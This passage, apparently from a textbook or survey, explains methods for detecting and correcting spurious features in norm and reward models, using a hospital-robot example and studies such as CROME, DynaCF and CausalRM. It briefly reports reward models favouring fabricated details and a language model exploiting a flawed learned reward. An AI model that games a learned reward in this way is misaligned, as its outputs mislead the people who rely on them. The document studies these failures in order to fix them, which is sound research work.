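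The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot". This drop may be appropriate, because a comment without its insulting word may no longer break the norm. A drop is evidence of a spurious pattern only if the edited comment should still have its old label. Ravuru and Srivastava report that 94 of 100 audited edits kept the correct label, which is good, but some edits that remove insults may still have the wrong label.

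UNMASK also misses features that a short piece of code can't express, such as a topic or a style of writing. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches with plain-language descriptions instead. A language model reads scored answers and proposes attributes that the reward model might favour. Rewriters then produce pairs of answers with and without each attribute. The search keeps attributes that the reward model favours but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours, then varies them and tests again. Three rewriters from different companies make the final edits, since they are unlikely to share side effects.

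The target was a reward model that led a public ranking at the time. Ten of the 17 suspected biases held up on new data. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search that found it began with a wrong guess about typing errors, then moved to repeated words, and then to the spaces.

A confirmed description of a reward model's preference can still be too narrow. The search found that the model gave higher scores to answers about made-up events when they included short, unsourced quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details of any kind, and these raised scores too. Because the model favored fabrication more broadly, a designer who removed only quotations would have left most of the problem in place.

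### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's scores. Given a question, two answers and which answer the reward model scored higher, the language model describes what the reward model seems to favour, such as "presents the answer in a cleaner, more organized format".

Two edits then test each explanation. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write explanations that pass both tests. Requiring both gives some protection against fat-handed edits, even without double rewriting, because a rewriter that always improves the text will help an explanation pass the first test but make it fail the second.

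The table gives the results for one reward model on 300 new pairs of answers, with three explanations per pair. The last column shows how often a judge, given only the explanation and the two answers, picked the answer the reward model scored higher.

| Source of the explanations | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both | Judge picks the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
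| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

RewardExplainer clearly beats the alternatives, but more than half of its explanations fail at least one test. On two other reward models, explanations from its versions passed both tests 38–45% of the time. The gap between the last two columns shows that an explanation can correctly describe how the preferred answer differs without naming what earned the higher score. Such an explanation confuses a correlate with a cause, which is the error the method is meant to find.

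The edits also sometimes change more than the intended feature. In one published example, the rewriter was supposed to make a response answer directly before giving context. The question was why cattle can fly, and the original answer wrongly implied that cattle have wings. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, which put the direct answer first but also stated the correct fact plainly. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03.

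From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, He and colleagues identified six likely biases:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished, expert-sounding wording
- repeating details that the user gave
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive
- attaching precise figures for uncertainty

They used these to build new training data, which is one kind of training on counterfactual pairs.

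*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a related method that turns a reward model into a readable scoring guide. Even if the guide reproduces the model's scores, researchers would still need to use edits to show that the model uses the same features.

### Saliency maps and image counterfactuals

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that a model's output is most sensitive to. Making one requires the model and an example input, and sometimes access to the model's internal calculations. A tester can use the map to decide which parts of the input to investigate, but it doesn't show what the model has learned about them.

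Michaud, Gleave and Russell used maps in this way in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 when it covered a goal block. A network learned to predict the reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move. The map was bright almost only on the second picture, although the true rule uses the first to locate the block. They guessed that the network predicted a reward whenever no block was visible, because an agent standing on the block hides it.

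Hand-made pictures confirmed the guess. The network wrongly predicted a reward close to 1 when there were no blocks, and close to 0 when there were two blocks and one was covered. Yet in an environment with two blocks, an agent trained on this reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The learned reward would have failed badly if the agent could have deleted the blocks. So confirming a fault doesn't show how an agent will behave, and we can't use the EPIC distance to find out without the true reward.

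Researchers have often interpreted saliency maps without confirming their interpretations by experiment. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that papers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and only three had further experimental evidence. One popular claim was that agents playing Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall, learn to aim at tunnels through it. If so, the bright region of the saliency map should move with the tunnel when the bricks are mirrored, but Atrey and colleagues found that it did not.

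Saliency maps are least useful when the tester doesn't already suspect a particular feature. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding one of these signals to an ordinary image made the models switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time. The maps highlighted the tag when the tester knew to use images containing it, but they were poor at revealing the blur. They also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it. In a study with 200 people, none of the explanation methods led participants to firmly reject a faulty model unless they knew which signals to look for.

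Interpreting features inside a network carries a similar risk. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 language models and found that features which looked moral mostly detected a moral word at the end of the prompt and responded much less to what the prompt described.

Image counterfactuals show what would have to change in an image to change a classifier's verdict. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) uses a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The method shifts the numbers in the direction that lowers the classifier's score, usually until the score has fallen by 0.6, and rebuilds the image. Other classifiers then score the old and new images. If a second classifier's score changes as much as the first one's,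 the ratio of the changes is 1, which suggests that the two use the same features.

The method detected a fault that Cohen and colleagues planted in a smile classifier. When they mixed in some of an eyebrow classifier's output, the ratio between the two classifiers for one image rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the rebuilt picture. The results also differed from the correlations in the training data. Being male and having a big nose were correlated in the labels, but the nose classifier made little use of that correlation. Pointy noses and smiles were barely correlated in the labels, yet the classifier for pointy noses responded to features of a smile.

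A rebuilt picture can contain only what the compressing network has learned to produce. If that network was trained only on pictures from the first ward, it might change the tray and the item on it together, and the tester could not tell which change lowered the score.

### Verdicts that the community has not given

All these tests require somebody to know the correct verdict. The figures in the crossed table are right only if the robot may move an idle item from a red tray. If the nurses object whenever anyone touches a red tray, even when the item is idle, then colour is a causal feature and the colour model's 0% in that cell should be 100%.

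The automated searches use other language models as judges. UNMASK uses Qwen3-32B to check that an edit preserves the label, and its judgments matched the human majority on 80.3% of 1,350 deliberately contested examples from the sentence task. Wang and colleagues use Claude to recognise worse answers. That is reasonable for triple spaces, which hardly anyone wants, but a language model cannot apply the customs of one ward unless somebody supplies them.

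Sometimes nobody knows the correct label for a test case. The nurses may never have had to decide whether a machine may clear a red tray while its owner is out of the room, because before the robot arrived, a colleague who was unsure could ask the owner. The hospital can ask the nurses now, but they may be creating a norm when they answer instead of reporting one. If they disagree, that case has no correct label, and the model's accuracy on it is undefined until they settle the question.

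## Retraining with counterfactual pairs and other remedies

Once the nurses have confirmed that the robot may move an idle item from any tray, the hospital can retrain its norm model on examples in which tray colour no longer correlates with whether an item is in use. The most direct method is *counterfactual augmentation*, which adds counterfactual pairs, with each member correctly labelled, to the training data.

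In a label-changing pair, the verdict differs between the two cases. For example, a thermometer lies idle on a red tray, then a nurse starts using it on the same tray, so the robot may move it only in the first case. In a label-keeping pair, only the correlate changes, so the verdict stays the same. If the thermometer lies idle on a red tray and then on a white one, the robot may move it both times.

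Both kinds of pair break the link between colour and label. To make a label-keeping pair, the designer must already suspect that the model relies on the tray. A label-changing pair instead requires knowing what makes moving an item a violation. The designer doesn't need to have thought of trays, because the tray, the lighting and the nurse's uniform stay the same while the label changes.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses label-changing pairs for classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. The method finds two-word phrases in the second sentence that reveal the label. A language model then rewrites the first sentence until the label changes, so each phrase appears with conflicting labels about equally often.

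### How many copies the ward needs

In the original ward, tray colour correctly predicts use in 95% of cases and the sensor does in 90%. Suppose the hospital copies all 1,000 training cases, swaps the tray colour in each copy and keeps the label. Colour is now right in exactly one case of each pair, whether or not the sensor is right, so it carries no information and the best predictor ignores it. Accuracy in the original ward falls from 95% to 90%, because colour was useful there. In the new ward, where colour is random, accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

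Far fewer copies are enough to change the verdicts. When tray and sensor conflict, the tray is right in 95 of the original cases and the sensor in 45. Let $f$ be the share of cases, chosen at random, that the hospital copies. Most copies come from the 855 cases in which both cues were right, and swapping the tray turns each of these into a conflict in which the sensor is right. Only the 5 cases in which both cues were wrong become conflicts in which the tray is right. The best predictor therefore follows the sensor once

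$$45 + 855f > 95 + 5f, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad f > \frac{0.05}{0.85} \approx 0.059$$

So copies of about 6% of the cases suffice. A robot that weighs the model's estimate against a task reward needs more, however, because it uses the estimate itself and not just the verdict. If it again earns 10 for clearing an item and loses $\lambda$ times the estimate, these penalty weights make it clear the idle item on a red tray and leave the item in use on a white one:

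| Share of cases copied | Estimate for the idle item | Estimate for the item in use | Weights $\lambda$ that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.32 | None |
| 6% | 0.497 | 0.503 | 19.9 to 20.1 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 12.1 to 58.5 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 11.1 to 100 |

At 6%, the designer would have to hit the right weight almost exactly.

### When the edit also erases the evidence

All of this assumes that the swap changes nothing but the tray. Suppose instead that the sensor is a camera that looks for a cable between the item and the patient, and that the hospital edits its images. The editing program recolours the tray but also paints out any cable. The sensor then reads "idle" in every copy, while half of the labels still say "in use". Starting from 2,000 cases, to keep the numbers whole, the originals and copies together look like this:

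| Tray and sensor reading | In use | Idle | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, "in use" | 855 | 5 | In use |
| White, "in use" | 45 | 95 | Idle |
| Red, "idle" | 145 | 995 | Idle |
| White, "idle" | 955 | 905 | In use |

When an item is on a white tray, the retrained predictor treats an "idle" sensor reading as a sign that the item is in use. It is right 50% of the time in both wards, so retraining has made it much less accurate in the old ward and no more accurate in the new one.

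One safeguard is to check each edit before using it. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which a program edits an image to try to change the model's verdict, and a teacher, who may be a person, judges whether the causal feature changed. If only incidental features changed, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. The designer doesn't have to name the correlate, but the edits must be good enough to judge. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that slow, low-quality edits have long limited this method.

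### CROME

The best-studied case is the reward model for language models, which resembles a norm model because it also scores behaviour by learned standards.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose CROME, which starts from the causes of quality and never names a correlate. It builds its training data in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, lists attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness.
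2. Gemini improves one attribute of an answer that lost its comparison in the original data, or worsens one attribute of an answer that won. The original and the rewrite form a label-changing pair, with the better version marked as preferred.
3. The system attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie.

The ties deal with features that change along with the causes. A clearer answer is often longer too, so the label-changing pairs could still teach the model to reward length. When both answers are irrelevant to the question, neither length nor clarity should earn anything. For a tie, training minimises

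$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and reaches 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues started from about 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. They kept mainly the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. They compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. The figures are for reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B-IT and read both answers together.

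| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons from the training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, a public test | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety questions only | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench, the same test after edits that should not matter | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

As in the ward, accuracy fell slightly on the original source but rose elsewhere. A trainer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked RRM. Among reward models that score each answer separately, RRM also beat CROME on RewardBench's harder chat questions, by 69.2% to 65.8%.

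Training on only the original comparisons and label-changing pairs did worse than any version that also included ties. This bears on the paper's theorem that the number of irrelevant attributes hardly affects the error, because the proof assumes that editing a cause leaves every irrelevant attribute unchanged. Real edits also change some irrelevant attributes, and the ties are included for that reason.

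Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME under selection by having a language model write several answers to each harmful request and a reward model choose one. With an ordinarily trained reward model, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% with two candidates to 42.1% with 32. With CROME it rose from 32.2% to 39.4%, so CROME reduced the increase but did not prevent it. Choosing among 32 answers is mild pressure compared with reinforcement learning, and the study did not train a language model on CROME's scores or an agent in an environment.

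### DynaCF

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers to decide how much weight to give each training example, rather than adding them as examples. Fixed rules remove headings, bullet points, repetition or confident phrasing from the answer that raters chose, and leave the rejected answer unchanged. Simple checks discard edits that remove too much. In mathematics and code, for instance, an edit must keep every number.

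Let $m$ be the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $m_k$ the same margin after edit $k$. With $K$ edits, the example's sensitivity and weight are

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m - m_k| + \mu\,p_{\text{flip}}, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $p_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of edits after which the model prefers the rejected answer, and $\mu$ sets how much such flips count. If removing bullet points is the only edit and lowers the margin from 0.8 to 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the example keeps a weight of 0.7. If the margin falls to −0.2, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

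The weights have to be updated as the model learns. On RM-Bench, another public test, a reward model built on Qwen3-4B scored 69.0% after ordinary training. Weights calculated once, before training, reduced this to 66.4%, while continual updating raised it to 73.1%. With the larger Qwen3-8B, continual updating raised the score from 72.2% to 74.2%.

Most of the improvement came on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which style is a poor guide to quality. DynaCF raised the smaller model's accuracy on these from 41.3% to 50.0%. That is the same as guessing, so style no longer misled the model, but it still could not tell which answer was better. The larger model reached 54.4%.

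When Liu and colleagues also trained on the edited answers directly, the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on how much weight those answers received. This is only weak evidence against CROME, because the added pairs differed from CROME's. They only ranked the edited answer above the rejected one, with no ties and no changes to a causal attribute. The editing rules may also sometimes have removed useful content.

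Reweighting also needs examples that differ in how much they depend on the correlate. For the ward's best predictor, swapping the tray shifts the log-odds by $2 \times 2.94$, or about 5.9, in every case. Every case would therefore get the same minimum weight, and the predictor would keep relying on colour. The experiments used only text benchmarks, without interactive training or agents.

### CausalRM

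*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and leaves the data unchanged. A reward model first turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers. The paper's model, CausalRM, compresses this list into 128 numbers for the causes of quality and 512 for everything else, and computes the score from the 128 alone. A second network learns to predict the raters' choices from the 512, and training adjusts those numbers to make the prediction fail. The two sets together must also reproduce the original list, so that information isn't lost, and penalties limit how much information each set carries.

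It isn't obvious why this should separate causes from correlates. In the first ward, tray colour predicts the label 95% of the time, so a list that must not predict the label cannot contain colour. If the two lists together must still reproduce the original, colour has to go into the causal list, where it does harm. Yang and colleagues prove that the right split can be recovered under certain conditions, including enough variation in the data. Recordings from a single ward may well not meet those conditions.

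The experiments are more encouraging than the argument. In one, the researchers created a spurious correlate by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In testing, they added it to both kinds with a probability of 30%. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2%, which was 11.4 percentage points lower than when it was trained and tested on clean data. CausalRM scored 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points. ODIN and a penalty called MMD, which both need the designer to specify the correlate, scored 66.7% and 67.1%.

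Yang and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train language models by reinforcement learning, which neither of the other two studies did. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems that differ from the training data. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also change the internal representation.

| Reward model | Accuracy of the reward model | Correct answers after training on it |
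|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Before this training, the language model answered 80.0% of questions correctly. InfoRM was about as accurate as the ordinary reward model, but the language model trained on it got far worse, another case of reward misidentification. It often stopped without giving a final answer in the required form. CausalRM performed best, but only 1.1 points better than GoalRM. The tasks still required single answers to questions, not sequences of actions in a shared space.

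### Asking raters for their reasons

Simulated robots come closer to that setting. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction $\psi$ in the space where the reward model represents a recording as a point $\phi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

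$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$ account for the rater's choice. The stricter of two versions also keeps the reward from $\phi_{\perp}$ about equal for the two recordings.

In four tasks, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task that cube was always the same colour during training. The researchers then swapped the colours. Using camera images of the picking task, an ordinary reward model scored the right recording higher only 17% of the time, compared with 53% for a model trained on all four tasks without reasons and 96% for the stricter version with reasons. With numerical readings instead of images, the gap was much smaller (54%, 71% and 77%), and in the pulling task the reasons slightly lowered accuracy.

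Not every comparison needs a reason. In a two-task version with numerical readings, accuracy on picking was 82% when all comparisons had reasons and 78% when only a quarter did.

Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often after the colours changed. But the raters were simulated and always gave the true reason, and the policies learned from fixed recordings. An agent that can try out new behaviour would be a harder test of the reward, as the spinning robot arm was in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

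People can also supply the hint after training. *Clarify* (2024) lets users describe in plain language the feature a classifier wrongly relies on, so nobody has to list possible correlates in advance.

### Remedies without edited copies

*Worst-group training* divides the examples into groups $g$ by label and correlate, and minimises the average loss $\ell$ in whichever group is worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta \mid g\big]$$

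where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In the ward, a model that goes by colour gets every mismatched tray wrong, while one that goes by the sensor is 90% accurate in all four groups, so this training favours the sensor. It relies entirely on the 50 mismatched trays in each thousand, however, and a large network may memorise them.

Worst-group training cannot help when the training data contain no mismatched examples. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that in training a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The correct label depended on the vehicle. On test pictures that mixed the combinations, Group DRO, a standard form of worst-group training, did no better than guessing.

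*Invariance training* compares environments instead of groups. Srivastava and colleagues mention a well-known version, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for predictors that work in every environment. If colour predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in one ward and 70% in another, while the sensor is correct 90% of the time in both, only the sensor's relation to the label is stable. But if every ward arranges its trays the same way, colour's relation to the label is stable too, so the method can't rule it out. If the wards have different norms, the method may discard a feature that really matters in one of them.

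The hospital could also collect new cases in which a tray's colour does not match its use. By the same arithmetic as before, adding 56 staged cases with mismatched trays to the original thousand would make the best predictor follow the sensor. About 125 ordinary recordings from the new ward would have the same effect, because half of the trays there are mismatched. Collecting new cases takes more work than making 60 copies, but nothing has to be painted out and the nurses supply the labels. Minimax regret automates the search for such cases when the reward is already correct.

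Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by asking only where plausible models disagree. Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. It trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each must fit the labelled training data, but on unlabelled cases from the new situation their predictions must be as close as possible to statistically independent. One head may then learn to go by the vehicle and another by the digit.
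2. It finds the new cases on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label them, and keeps the head that is right most often.

Requiring independence works better than requiring opposite answers, because a head that simply reverses another's predictions still uses the same feature.

With the digits and vehicles, one label was enough to pick the right head, and DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy while the other methods did no better than guessing. The team also tested it on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, after removing every training picture with a mismatched background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4% for DivDis and 34.8% for two models trained separately. But on photographs of faces, where the correlation was incomplete, DivDis reached 55.0% in the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a competing method whose settings were chosen using group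 labels. Without those labels, the competing method fell to 40.6%.

The unlabelled cases must come from a setting where the correlate fails. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that DivDis and a similar method became worse at finding the right feature as the correlation in the unlabelled data grew stronger. In the ward, the labels must also come from the new situation. If the hospital asked the nurses about the old ward's 140 conflicts between tray and sensor, their answers would match the tray 95 times, and the hospital would keep the wrong model.

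| Remedy | What the designer needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Label-keeping pairs | A named correlate and a way to change it alone |
| Label-changing pairs, as in CROME | Knowledge of what makes an act a violation |
| DynaCF | Rules for edits that should not affect the verdict |
| CausalRM | No named correlate, but data varied enough to separate it from the causes |
| Stated reasons | Raters who know their real reasons |
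| Worst-group training | A record of the correlate for each example, with some examples in every group |
| Invariance training | Several environments that share a norm but differ in the correlate |
| New separating cases | Access to such cases and someone to judge them |
| Queries on disagreements | Unlabelled cases in which the correlate fails, and someone to judge a few |

### When the "irrelevant" feature is part of the norm

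The main objection to augmentation is that it assumes an answer the norm model was supposed to learn. Swapping the trays and keeping the labels assumes that colour does not matter. If colour does matter in some cases, the copies of those cases have the wrong labels, and the model learns from them.

In a hypothetical ward with the same trays and sensor, red trays belong to patients in isolation, and the robot must never touch them, whether or not they are in use. A model that relies on colour is 100% accurate there. If the hospital adds a copy of every case with the tray colour swapped and the label unchanged, colour again carries no information about the label, and the retrained model relies on the sensor, which agrees with tray colour in 860 of 1,000 cases. Accuracy falls to 86% in this ward and to 50% in any ward with the same rule where colour and use are unrelated. The drop in held-out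 accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, because accuracy also drops when augmentation succeeds.

The same thing can happen with text. Srivastava and colleagues give formatting and politeness as examples of spurious attributes. Yet in their own worked example, a user asks for a table, and Gemini correctly lists format among the attributes that determine quality. DynaCF's rules remove bullet points and headings from ordinary answers and treat any large change in the score as a sign of a shortcut, even if the user asked for a list. Similarly, politeness may be the whole norm for a model that judges how people speak to one another.

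One remedy for spurious features in imitation learning can also remove the cues for norms that depend on place. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) trains an agent so that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. To keep the discriminator from using incidental features, the designer can record random behaviour in both the demonstrator's setting and the agent's, and train the discriminator not to distinguish between these recordings. This stops it from using differences in lighting or background. If the demonstrator worked in a library and the agent works in a canteen, it may also stop the discriminator from using the signs that a quiet voice is required only in the library.

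Deleting a feature entirely, as the search over feature masks does for imitation learners, carries the same risk, and so does leaving the decision to an automated search for unknown correlates.

Augmentation can still be used despite this objection, but the community needs to check the labels of the copies. The hospital could pick 30 swapped pairs at random and show the nurses both members of each. If the nurses give both members the same verdict in all 30, the hospital can be 95% confident that colour changes the verdict in fewer than about 10% of pairs. If they object to one kind of red tray, the hospital needs to relabel the copies of those cases but can keep the other labels. A sample of 30 could still miss a rule that applies to only a handful of trays.

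Queries on disagreements let the nurses answer the question from the start, and they can continue after the robot is deployed. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that forcing a model to judge every case, however ambiguous, may lead it to rely on spurious correlations, and suggests letting it abstain or ask for more information. A robot built this way would leave a tray in place when unsure about it and ask whose it is.
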